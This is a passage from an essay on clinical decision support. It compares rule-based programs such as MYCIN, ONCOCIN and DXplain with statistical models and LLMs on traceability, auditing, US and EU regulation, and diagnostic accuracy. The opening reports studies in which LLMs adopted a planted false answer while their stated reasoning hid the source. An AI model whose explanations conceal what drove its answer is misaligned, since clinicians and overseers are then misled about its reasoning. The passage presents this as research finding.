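| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 73% | 27% | 63% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 7% | 43% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 13% | 21% | 48% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often than the false evidence did, and their answers mentioned it less often. Of the answers that did not mention the assertion, 61% to 88% adopted the wrong option. A clinician reading those answers would have seen no sign that anything other than medical reasoning was involved.

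The longer reasoning mentioned the misleading sentence far more often, in 81% to 98% of the texts from the two models that reveal it. A mention does not necessarily mean that the sentence influenced the answer, since a model can repeat a claim in order to reject it. GPT-5.4's users see only the less informative text because its full reasoning is hidden, as it is for other leading commercial models.

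Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined 40 cases in which the 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the suggested option without mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning. They cut each reasoning text off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the suggestion, and let the model finish 30 times. When the original suggestion was false evidence, the model chose the wrong option at least half the time once it had about a third of the text. When it was a bare assertion, the model typically needed almost three-quarters. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer even after the suggestion was removed, but it left out where that influence came from.

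Scores for the quality of an explanation do not measure whether it reflects how the model reached its diagnosis. In *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) had physicians write explanations for the possible diagnoses in 570 clinical notes, then scored LLMs on how closely their explanations matched. A close match means that the explanation is medically plausible, but a model that had copied its diagnosis from a hint could score just as well.

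Plausible explanations can still be useful, even if they do not describe how the model reached its diagnosis. If a model gives sound textbook reasons, a doctor can check them against the patient and judge the argument for the diagnosis, as with a letter from a colleague.

### The same tests on a logical trace

In the planted-hint test, adding the fact `hint(embolism_ruled_out)` to Ana's record has no effect on the program for ruling out pulmonary embolism, because no rule refers to it. If a programmer writes a rule that uses the hint, and the program reaches its conclusion through that rule, the full trace shows the hint. An LLM has no fixed boundary between what it may use and what it must ignore, because any word in the prompt can affect the answer.

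The stricter version of the program cannot rule out an embolism if any one of the eight recorded "no" answers is missing. Its trace lists everything in the record that the conclusion depended on.

A point score, a learned rule list or an additive model would pass these tests too, since a reader can see every input it uses and what each one contributes. The third premise is therefore wrong about these models, several of which doctors already use. It holds for neural networks with post-hoc explanations, and for LLMs as researchers had tested them by late 2026. The difference matters most after a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who traces the mistake to a rule, or to the asthma term in an additive model, has found something that affected the result and that a developer can change, but a bad step in an LLM's reasoning may have played no part in its answer.

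## Checking a system before and after use

The fourth premise of the case for rules is that people can check them before and after use. Auditing a system requires four things:

- Reproducibility: the same input gives the same output.
- Traceability: someone can follow an output back to what caused it.
- Records: the hospital keeps the inputs, the software version and the medical sources behind each output.
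- Advance checking: people can find faults without waiting for a patient to reveal them.

Rule-based programs make reproducibility and traceability easy. The same facts and rules always have the same stable models, and an auditor can trace a wrong conclusion to a particular rule or fact, as researchers have found with some of DXplain's errors. Good records depend on the people who run the system. Clinics can neglect them with any kind of software, and hospitals have had rule-based alerts that broke without anyone noticing. Rules have their clearest advantage in checks before use, because a computer can examine all of them without any patient records.

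### The ONCOCIN rule checker

ONCOCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on chemotherapy for cancer patients in treatment trials. In their 1982 paper *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a tool for checking ONCOCIN's rules. They pointed out that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors, and that developers cannot run any until much of the program exists.

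ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check than MYCIN's because they had no certainty factors. Each rule set one value, such as a dose, and once a rule had succeeded the program tried no others for that value. The checker worked in five steps:

1. Sort the rules into sets, each of which decides one value in one context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination.
2. List every condition that any rule in the set uses.
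3. Build a table with a row for each combination of those conditions.
4. Enter in each row the rules that would succeed and what they would conclude.
5. Report any conflicting, redundant, subsumed or missing rules.

Two rules that succeed in the same row conflict if their conclusions differ and are redundant if their conclusions are the same. A rule is subsumed if another rule reaches the same conclusion with only some of its conditions, since the simpler rule succeeds whenever the longer one does. A rule is missing if no rule succeeds in a given row.

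In the example that Suwa and his coauthors print, someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the change had caused errors. The rules set the dose of cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug, in a combination called CVP. They depend on three conditions, which give eight rows:

| Blood counts | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that succeed | Finding |
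|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Yes | Yes | 80 | None |
| Adequate | Yes | No | Default only | None |
| Adequate | No | Yes | 82 | None |
| Adequate | No | No | Default only | None |
| Low | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667 | Redundant |
| Low | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Low | No | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
| Low | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76, the default, applies when blood counts are adequate and no other rule has succeeded. It raises the previous dose by 50 milligrams per square metre of body surface area.

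The conflict could have harmed a patient. Rule 69 reduces the dose for low blood counts, and Rule 600 does not. ONCOCIN would have used whichever it tried first, so a patient with low counts might have received the unreduced dose. The missing rules leave the program without a dose for any patient with low counts who is not in the first cycle after radiation. For each gap, the checker prints a draft rule with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank for a specialist.

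Of the problems the checker reports, only a conflict is certain to be an error. Rules 67 and 667 are redundant, but they do no harm until someone edits one and forgets the other. In a program with certainty factors, though, redundant rules would count the same evidence twice. An expert might also write a subsumed rule on purpose, to add a little weight in a special case. Some rows need no rule because they describe patients who cannot exist, such as pregnant men. A specialist therefore has to review whatever the checker reports.

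Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe how the checker performed while colleagues were still writing ONCOCIN's rules. It found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, which led the team to realise that several yes-or-no items were really values of a single item. The specialists and programmers found the tables much easier to read than separate rules. The researchers did not report how many errors the checker found or missed.

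Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table. Three conditions give 8 rows, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. ONCOCIN's checker split large tables into smaller ones for display, but a million rows are too many for a person to read in any format.

The checker also compared only rules that decided the same value, so it could miss a contradiction that emerged from a chain of rules. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, include such contradictions in a broader type of fault that they call ambivalence. A rule base is ambivalent if some permissible set of inputs leads it to a combination of conclusions that experts have declared impossible. Finding ambivalence takes more computation because the tool must follow the chains.

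Preece and his coauthors treat everything such tools find as a symptom of a possible mistake. For example, a rule may look redundant because someone left out one of its conditions. Deleting the rule would then remove the warning but leave the mistake. Their definitions also exclude certainty factors, so a tool built on those definitions would not flag Clancey's three umbrella rules, which were each reasonable alone but gave a bad answer together.

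### Searching for a counterexample

A computer can search tables that are too big for a person to read. In formal verification, someone states a property that should hold for every possible patient, and a program either proves it or finds one for whom it fails.

The program for ruling out pulmonary embolism is small enough to verify in a few lines. It should never rule out an embolism while one of the eight PERC questions is unanswered. For a patient whose doctor already thinks embolism unlikely, the check looks like this:

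```
question(age; pulse; oxygen; blood; estrogen; clot; surgery; leg).
1 { answer(Q,yes) ; answer(Q,no) ; answer(Q,blank) } 1 :- question(Q).

positive   :- answer(Q,yes).
unanswered :- answer(Q,blank).
ruled_out  :- not positive.

:- not ruled_out.
:- not unanswered.
```

The second line lets the solver choose one answer to each question, which allows 3⁸, or 6,561, records. The line for `ruled_out` copies the logic of the original program, where a blank counts as a "no". The last two lines keep only the records that break the property, so each stable model is a counterexample. There are 255 of them, one for each way of leaving at least one question blank and answering "no" to the rest. They include the case of the missing estrogen answer, so a programmer could have found that fault before any nurse was interrupted.

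Changing the line to `ruled_out :- not positive, not unanswered.` leaves the program with no stable models, which proves that no record of this kind can break the property. Test cases could not prove this.

Clinical guidelines are harder to verify because they describe actions over time. To verify, for example, that no patient receives a drug before someone has checked for an allergy to it, a program has to explore every sequence of actions and test results that the guideline permits. Someone must first translate the guideline from prose into a formal language and decide what its vague phrases mean.

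Such a search can also compare a program with the guideline it encodes. The heart-failure system described earlier seemed to forbid pairs of drugs, although the guideline warned only against combining three. Its programmers could have used a solver to search for a patient to whom the system would give both an ACE inhibitor and an aldosterone antagonist. If the solver had found none, they would have known that their rules were stricter than the guideline.

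Verification only checks rules against properties that people have written, so a consistent set of rules can still be medically wrong. If a programmer typed the minimum oxygen saturation in PERC as 59% instead of 95%, the program would have no conflicts or gaps and would pass the test for blank answers. But it could rule out embolism in patients dangerously short of oxygen. Checking another property could catch this mistake, but only if the person who wrote that property knew the correct limit.

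Even a perfect copy of PERC is only as good as the evidence for PERC. Kline and colleagues needed thousands of patients to measure the 1.0% rate of clots and deaths, which logical analysis could not have produced. Preece and his coauthors accept that verification cannot replace testing on cases, but they recommend verifying first to remove many errors and make the testing more productive.

### Checking whether care followed a guideline

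The same methods can check the care that patients received. Spiotta, Terenziani and Theseider Dupré (2017), in *Temporal Conformance Analysis and Explanation of Clinical Guidelines Execution*, built an ASP program that compares a hospital's record of a case with a guideline. It also uses rules for general medical knowledge, because doctors often have good reasons to depart from a guideline.

Their example is a patient with a broken hip who also has a cough and a fever. Under the British guideline, as they encode it, surgery should take place within 36 hours of admission, and rehabilitation should start the day after surgery. The staff missed both deadlines. They also took a chest X-ray and gave antibiotics, neither of which is in the hip guideline.

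One general rule explains the X-ray and the antibiotics, because a patient with a cough and a fever may have a chest infection. Treating that infection alongside the fracture also accounts for the late surgery. The other delay involves a rule that rehabilitation should wait while the patient has pain in the legs. The patient had such pain from hour 55 to hour 143 after admission, and rehabilitation began at hour 146. The solver considers three interpretations:

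- The staff ignored the rule about pain, so rehabilitation was late.
- The rule about pain replaced the guideline's deadline, so rehabilitation started at an acceptable time.
- Both applied, so no acceptable time existed.

The solver selects the interpretation with the fewest departures from the rules, which here is the second. If the patient had felt no pain, the solver would have reported that rehabilitation started late.

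This preference favours the staff. If any rule could excuse a delay, the program reports no discrepancy, even if the real cause was a shortage of physiotherapists. Spiotta and his coauthors state that they do not judge whether the treatment was appropriate. Their method also needs a log with the start and end times of every action, which many hospitals do not have. They tested its speed on artificial guidelines and records. The largest test, with 100 actions in the guideline and 120 general rules, took the solver about four minutes, which is acceptable for a review after the event.

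ASP can also check the patient record. *Interactive Clinical Validation with ASP Chef in the RADIOAMICA Project* (Alviano, Macrì and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for inconsistencies in the records of people with brain tumours. One rule flags patients over 60 with a type of astrocytoma that is rare at that age. Another forbids a record of glioblastoma with a mutation in an IDH gene, because the World Health Organization's 2021 classification defines glioblastoma as a tumour without such a mutation.

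They write the check on age as an ordinary rule that names the patient, and the check on glioblastoma as an integrity constraint. Their small example loads four patients together, so a single record that violates the constraint would leave the whole program with no stable model, and the solver would report that something was wrong without identifying the patient. An ordinary rule would be more useful to an auditor for both checks.

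### Auditing a statistical model

Some statistical models allow the same exhaustive checks as rules. The learned list for stroke risk cannot contain a conflict, because only the first matching line counts, and it cannot have a gap, because its last line covers everyone else. A computer could also list every possible input to a point score like CHADS₂. A neural network that reads X-rays or free text has far too many possible inputs to check exhaustively, so auditors have to test a sample.

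Developers usually set aside some patients' records before training and test the finished model on them to see whether the patterns it learned apply beyond its training data. Records from another hospital make a harder test, because the equipment, population and staff habits differ. Testing on records from the same hospitals cannot expose a misleading pattern that is also in the training data, as the asthma case showed.

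An auditor should also check calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease. Among patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the disease. The sore-throat calculation that treated the four signs as independent was badly calibrated, giving 49% instead of 30% for patients who had all four. The AUC would not reveal this error, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. A doctor who used these estimates to prescribe antibiotics above a fixed probability would treat too many people.

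Average results can hide poor performance in a smaller group. Suppose a model detects 828 of 900 cancers (92%) in one group of patients and 72 of 100 (72%) in another. Its overall detection rate is 90%. An auditor can find the gap between the groups only if the test data include each patient's group and enough patients from the smaller one.

After a model goes into use, an auditor relies on logs of the inputs, the outputs and the exact version of the software. The hospital that traced its false alarms to a new camera could do so because it had kept all three. Hospitals that use a model over the internet cannot repeat an earlier test if the supplier has since replaced the model.

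### Decision2Care

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build an AI agent whose decisions an auditor can review one by one. The system, Decision2Care, orders tests and reaches a diagnosis, as LLM agents do, but it writes no reasoning.

The system consists of a neural network and a conventional program called the controller. The network reads the patient's record so far and assigns a probability to each option in a series of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The controller then applies fixed rules to those probabilities. For example, it takes the action with the highest probability, and it orders a particular blood test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. The log contains every question, the record the network used to answer it, all the probabilities and the controller's rule. A typical case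 involved 233 questions and took 2.2 seconds.

Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on past records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. Its diagnoses were correct 86.5% of the time. An LLM-based agent scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on the model, and took more than 90 seconds per case.

One patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the system assigned a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though it had been removed, and 0.05 to a pulmonary embolism. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan, so a reviewer can see which result changed the assessment. However, the researchers obtained these probabilities by asking the network extra questions about the saved records, and the controller did not use them to choose its actions.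 Still, the diagnosis that the system would have given usually changed at the same step as the probabilities or the next one.

The system is fast enough that an auditor can also remove a test result from a case and run it again. In the 37 pancreatitis cases that included the two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes, removing those tests lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other kind of evidence made no difference. This is stronger evidence than a written explanation because it shows what the diagnosis depended on.

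After each case, the network also gave a probability that its own diagnosis was right. At a threshold of 0.70, the system kept 269 of the 546 cases and referred the rest to a clinician. It diagnosed 265 of the 269 correctly. In each of the four errors, its confidence had jumped from below 0.5 to above 0.7 after a single imaging report. In one, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system adopted that diagnosis, but the recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. When the researchers removed these reports, the system reached the recorded diagnosis in three of the four cases.

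One of the four may not have been a real mistake. The scan took place the day after gallbladder surgery. The system diagnosed the bleeding described in the report, but the hospital had recorded the inflammation that led to the operation.

This tracing shows the auditor that one input report changed the diagnosis, but not why the network gave a radiologist's wording so much weight. Unlike MYCIN, the network has no rule to edit. Decision2Care's developers could instead change the controller, for example by making it seek a second reading whenever one report decides a case, but they would then have to test the whole system again.

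The system is also not fully reproducible, because the network does not always give the same answer to the same request. Accuracy varied from 85.9% to 87.0% over five runs. Two other networks the researchers ran on their own hardware did about as well as the original, so a hospital could at least keep a fixed copy and control when it changes. Bao and colleagues have not yet assessed calibration, so nobody knows whether a probability of 0.96 means the system is right 96% of the time. They also have not yet tested whether clinicians would use the log, or use it well.

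The fourth premise is therefore correct about rules but overstates how much they differ from opaque models. Only rules and other readable models allow a proof that covers every possible patient, or a repair to one identifiable part. But an auditor can still log and test an opaque model and trace its output to the evidence it used.

### Independent review under US law

American law gives developers a reason to make their software reviewable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

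1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA published its interpretation of these criteria in 2022. That interpretation drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued a revised version on January 6, 2026 and replaced it with a lightly corrected one on January 29. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not legally binding, but it describes for developers how the agency intends to apply the law.

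For the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended users, intended patients and required inputs. They should describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and on what data. The output should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected inputs, which the first version of the PERC program did not do.

One of the agency's examples of acceptable software suggests treatments for advanced kidney disease by applying a practice guideline. It identifies the guideline, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and points out any missing information. A rule-based system with a good trace can do all of this.

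In a contrasting example, software uses a model trained on 100,000 cases to suggest what to do after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because the developer does not fully disclose which information the model uses, gives too little detail about the training and test data, and does not show which variables most influenced a recommendation.

All three are failures to disclose information, and a developer could correct them without making the model readable. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods a developer may describe, and applies the same standard however complex or secret the software is. It does not specify that an account of the key variables must accurately reflect how the model uses them. A developer might therefore offer a SHAP chart, which can mislead a doctor about an individual patient.

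Readable software can also fail the criterion when a doctor must act urgently, because the FDA considers the doctor unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. One example is software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report to decide whether a stroke patient needs a particular drug. It remains a medical device, however simple the score. The sore-throat rules would probably meet the criterion if the program presented them with their source. PERC is less certain to meet it because doctors use it in emergency departments, where the FDA might consider the decision urgent.

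A neural network that scores photographs of the throat is a medical device because it analyses images, no matter how good its explanations are. It can still be sold, but the FDA can require evidence about its safety and performance.

Under the guidance, the third criterion normally requires software to give a list of options, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may therefore offer a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable and a professional reviews the result.

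### Disclosure in American health records

A separate set of federal rules covers decision support inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a rule that ONC completed in late 2023 was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health record software.

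That rule, known as HTI-1, distinguished two kinds of decision support. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the "predictive" kind uses models derived from training data, while the "evidence-based" kind covers more traditional alerts and reminders. The distinction depends on the source of the knowledge, not its form, so a rule list learned from patient records would count as predictive.

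Developers had to disclose much more about predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists basic items such as a citation for the medical source, the developer, the funder and the dates of release and revision. The full list for predictive tools had 31 items. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recounts that since January 2025 these have included the tool's intended use, known risks, training data, test performance and maintenance plan. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. The disclosures became known as model cards, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to nutrition labels in a letter about ONC's plan to abolish them.

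ONC went ahead with that plan in a final rule called HTI-5, released on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the agency removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had originally proposed. But Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the model cards were among the requirements it dropped.

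ONC's rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after publication, with a few provisions following on January 1, 2027. After that, hospitals that want the information in a model card will have to negotiate for it with their suppliers. This matters more for statistical models than for rule-based systems, because a doctor can read a diagnostic rule without a model card but cannot infer a model's training data from its output.

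### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to some rule-based systems as well as to statistical models. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. The Act's introductory text lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that allow this, but excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules written entirely by people.

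MYCIN would count as AI under the Act, since the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of the knowledge-based approach. The three sore-throat rules on a clinic's tablets probably would not, because the program only matches a patient to a fixed instruction. The nine lines of the PERC program are harder to classify, because a programmer could write them as a simple checklist or run them through a general reasoning engine like s(CASP), and the doctor would get the same answer either way. Software outside the Act may still have to meet EU law on medical devices.

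Diagnostic software is "high-risk" under the Act if it counts as AI and is a medical device that an outside body must assess. A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, and developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the sore-throat program had kept such a log, the clinic could have checked what its nurse entered for the patient who later returned with rheumatic fever.

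High-risk systems must also be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret their output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups of patients. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and watch for automation bias. None of this requires a readable model, so a neural network can comply if its developer tests and documents it well enough.

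The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is less than a full trace. The right applies only to listed high-risk uses, which include emergency patient triage but not diagnostic programs that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date gives developers of diagnostic software a year longer than the original Act did.

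## Accuracy and the range of cases covered

The fifth premise of the case for rules is that being able to read and check a system justifies the loss in coverage and the work of upkeep. The loss in coverage depends on how often readable systems find the right diagnosis, and for how many kinds of patient. Researchers have measured this since the 1970s, but their percentages are hard to compare because some studies require a system to name the single right disease, while others accept it anywhere on a list of 25.

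### Abdominal pain in Leeds and elsewhere

The best-known early success was a statistical model. In *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972), de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues compared a computer with doctors on 304 patients who had sudden abdominal pain. Hasman notes in a later commentary that all the patients were in one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The program applied Bayes' theorem to the findings that doctors recorded, and chose among seven conditions such as appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and pain with no specific cause. It assumed that the findings were independent and that each patient had only one disease, which are known as the "Idiot Bayes" assumptions. It was right for 91.8% of the patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each one.

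The program's probabilities came from the records of earlier patients. In a follow-up study, the Leeds group replaced them with clinicians' estimates of the same frequencies, and accuracy fell from about 91% to about 82%. The model's form had not changed, so the loss came from using expert opinion instead of data.

Other hospitals did not match the Leeds results, even after researchers adjusted the program for local rates of disease. Musen, Shahar and Shortliffe (2006), in *Clinical Decision-Support Systems*, think the most likely reason is that doctors interpret findings differently. For example, doctors in Leeds might record rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor suddenly stops pressing on the abdomen) in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of other patients, a likelihood ratio of 4. If doctors elsewhere record it more freely, in 90% and 45%, the ratio is only 2, but the program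 still multiplies the odds of appendicitis by 4. Expert-written rules have the same weakness, because they also depend on how doctors interpret findings.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a much larger trial, covering eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of the doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% in the period before the computer arrived to 65.3% in the period when they could use it. These figures measure the accuracy of doctors with and without the program, not of the program alone, and both are well below what senior doctors in Leeds had achieved unaided.

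### A blinded test of MYCIN

MYCIN's builders had trouble measuring its accuracy because specialists often disagree about the right treatment. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes two early studies, each with 15 cases of bacteria in the blood. In both, specialists approved of about 75% of the program's advice. The builders found this disappointing, but they did not know how much approval a human expert would have received. The specialists also knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter.

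The third study fixed both problems. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, used ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a doctor who did not know MYCIN's rules. Each case had ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and eight came from people at Stanford: five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a program had produced some of them.

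| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most specialists approved |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

None of the human prescribers scored higher than MYCIN's 65%, which would look poor without that comparison. MYCIN led the best-rated faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows that the program was about as good as the specialists. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, while human prescribers failed to do so seven times, five of them for a single patient with tuberculous meningitis. A subtle clue in that case was that headache and other symptoms had lasted a week before admission. Yu and his coauthors credit the program's strong results partly to its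 checking such risk factors every time.

The study tested the choice of treatment, which is easier to get right than a diagnosis because one drug can cover several organisms. The field was also very narrow, since MYCIN had rules for infections of the blood, the bladder and the lining of the brain, but none for pneumonia. The study used only ten cases, though Yu and colleagues mention less formal testing on several hundred more. Still, it is good evidence that a program made of readable rules can match specialists within a small area of medicine.

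### Programs for the whole of internal medicine

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered a much wider area, with weighted profiles like DXplain's for more than 500 diseases. Patients often have more than one disease, so the program worked in rounds:

1. Score every disease on how well it explains the patient's findings.
2. Group the leading disease with its competitors, which are diseases that explain much the same findings.
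3. Ask questions until one member of the group is clearly ahead, and conclude that the patient has it.
4. Set aside the findings that this disease explains, and start again with those that remain.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on 19 hospital cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses between them. INTERNIST-1 found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal found 35.

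Some of INTERNIST-1's failures came from its design. It could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared. It sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease and set the finding aside, which could affect later rounds. It also could not explain its reasoning properly, even though people had written all its knowledge.

*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians assembled 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each. The programs included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, each program suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists, but added about two per case that the experts had not thought of and agreed were relevant. The programs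 were therefore more useful as reminders than as replacements for an expert, and a doctor still had to recognise the irrelevant suggestions.

These broad programs all used disease profiles with numerical weights rather than chains of if-then rules like MYCIN's, so their results provide little evidence of how accurate a purely rule-based program could be across general medicine.

### DXplain against two language models

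DXplain was still in use in 2024, when Feldman and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini 1.5. The researchers work at the laboratory that develops DXplain. The 36 cases came from real patients at three academic medical centres, and the diagnoses were based on definitive tests, follow-up or autopsy. The laboratory had held the cases for more than 20 years without using them to build DXplain. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases had never been published, so the answers were probably not in the LLMs' training data.

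The LLMs received the text of each case and a request to list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain could not read the text, so six doctors from outside the DXplain team marked the findings, three to each case. The researchers kept a finding if at least two of the three marked it. Two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, then matched each finding to a term in the program's vocabulary. They ran DXplain once with all the findings and once with only those the doctors considered relevant to the diagnosis.

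| | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With laboratory results** | | | | |
| Correct diagnosis in top 25 | 72% | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| Correct diagnosis in top 5 | 39% | 39% | 36% | 22% |
| **Without laboratory results** | | | | |
| Correct diagnosis in top 25 | 56% | 50% | 42% | 39% |
| Correct diagnosis in top 5 | 28% | 28% | 19% | 28% |

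None of the differences between DXplain and the LLMs was statistically significant. The 72% and 64% rates represent 26 and 23 cases, a difference of three patients. With so few cases, DXplain's true rate on similar patients could plausibly be from about 56% to 84%. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes the laboratory, titled its summary *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

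DXplain's lead also depended on how people entered the findings. Doctors currently enter only the ones they consider relevant, and when the researchers did the same, DXplain's score with laboratory results was identical to GPT-4's. In a sample of the cases, all three doctors picked the same finding as relevant only 20% of the time, and half of the findings that anyone considered relevant were picked by only one doctor. Two doctors using DXplain on the same patient could therefore easily get different lists of diagnoses.

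The ranking of the LLMs' answers is uncertain too. Feldman and colleagues cite a report by Rutledge, who gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the correct diagnosis among its top six answers 61% of the time. They consider this close to their own 64%, but their figure counts correct diagnoses anywhere in the top 25. In their test, GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis in the top five in only 36% of cases. One extra place is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Asking for 25 diagnoses may have led the model to order them differently. If so, the study understated how well GPT-4 could do for a doctor who asked for fewer.

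The LLMs in the study date from early 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The results show that an expert-built program with readable contents was competitive with the LLMs of that time, but not how it would compare with the models of late 2026.

### Why DXplain missed nine cases

DXplain failed to list the correct diagnosis for nine of the 36 patients in any of its four runs, although its knowledge base had a profile for every one of the diseases. Because the researchers could inspect those profiles, they could explain the misses:

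- Some patients had a rare disease but only vague findings, such as fever, chills and anaemia. DXplain ranks common diseases above rare ones when the findings support both about equally.
- The profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disease in which abnormal proteins clump together in the blood, lacked an entry for one such protein, IgM kappa.
- A patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta had had chest pain for three weeks. The profile counted such a long illness too heavily against the diagnosis.
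- A patient with bleeding around the brain had none of the classic signs. The illness had lasted two weeks, which is unusually long, and the case notes stated that a head scan showed no such bleeding.

Bayes' theorem can rank a rare disease below a common one even when every finding favors the rare disease. Suppose the common disease is 100 times as frequent, and each vague finding is twice as likely in the rare disease. Six such findings multiply the odds of the rare disease by 64, so the common disease still ranks first until there is a seventh. This ranking is right for most patients. Some versions of DXplain reduce the problem by listing the top rare diseases separately.

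The errors in the profiles of cryoglobulinaemia and the torn aorta are the study's best evidence for the value of a readable knowledge base. A developer can add the missing protein or reduce the weight and then run the case again. Reducing the weight would affect every patient with prolonged chest pain, so the developer would also have to check that it didn't push other diagnoses too far down the list. GPT-4 has no such entries, so nobody could have traced the 12 cases it missed to a particular one.

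The systems often missed the correct diagnosis in different cases. DXplain listed it in 7 of the 12 cases that GPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed. At least one of the LLMs listed it in 6 of the 9 cases that DXplain missed. At least one of the three systems therefore listed the correct diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases, which is why Feldman and colleagues suggest combining the systems.

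### What newer language models can do

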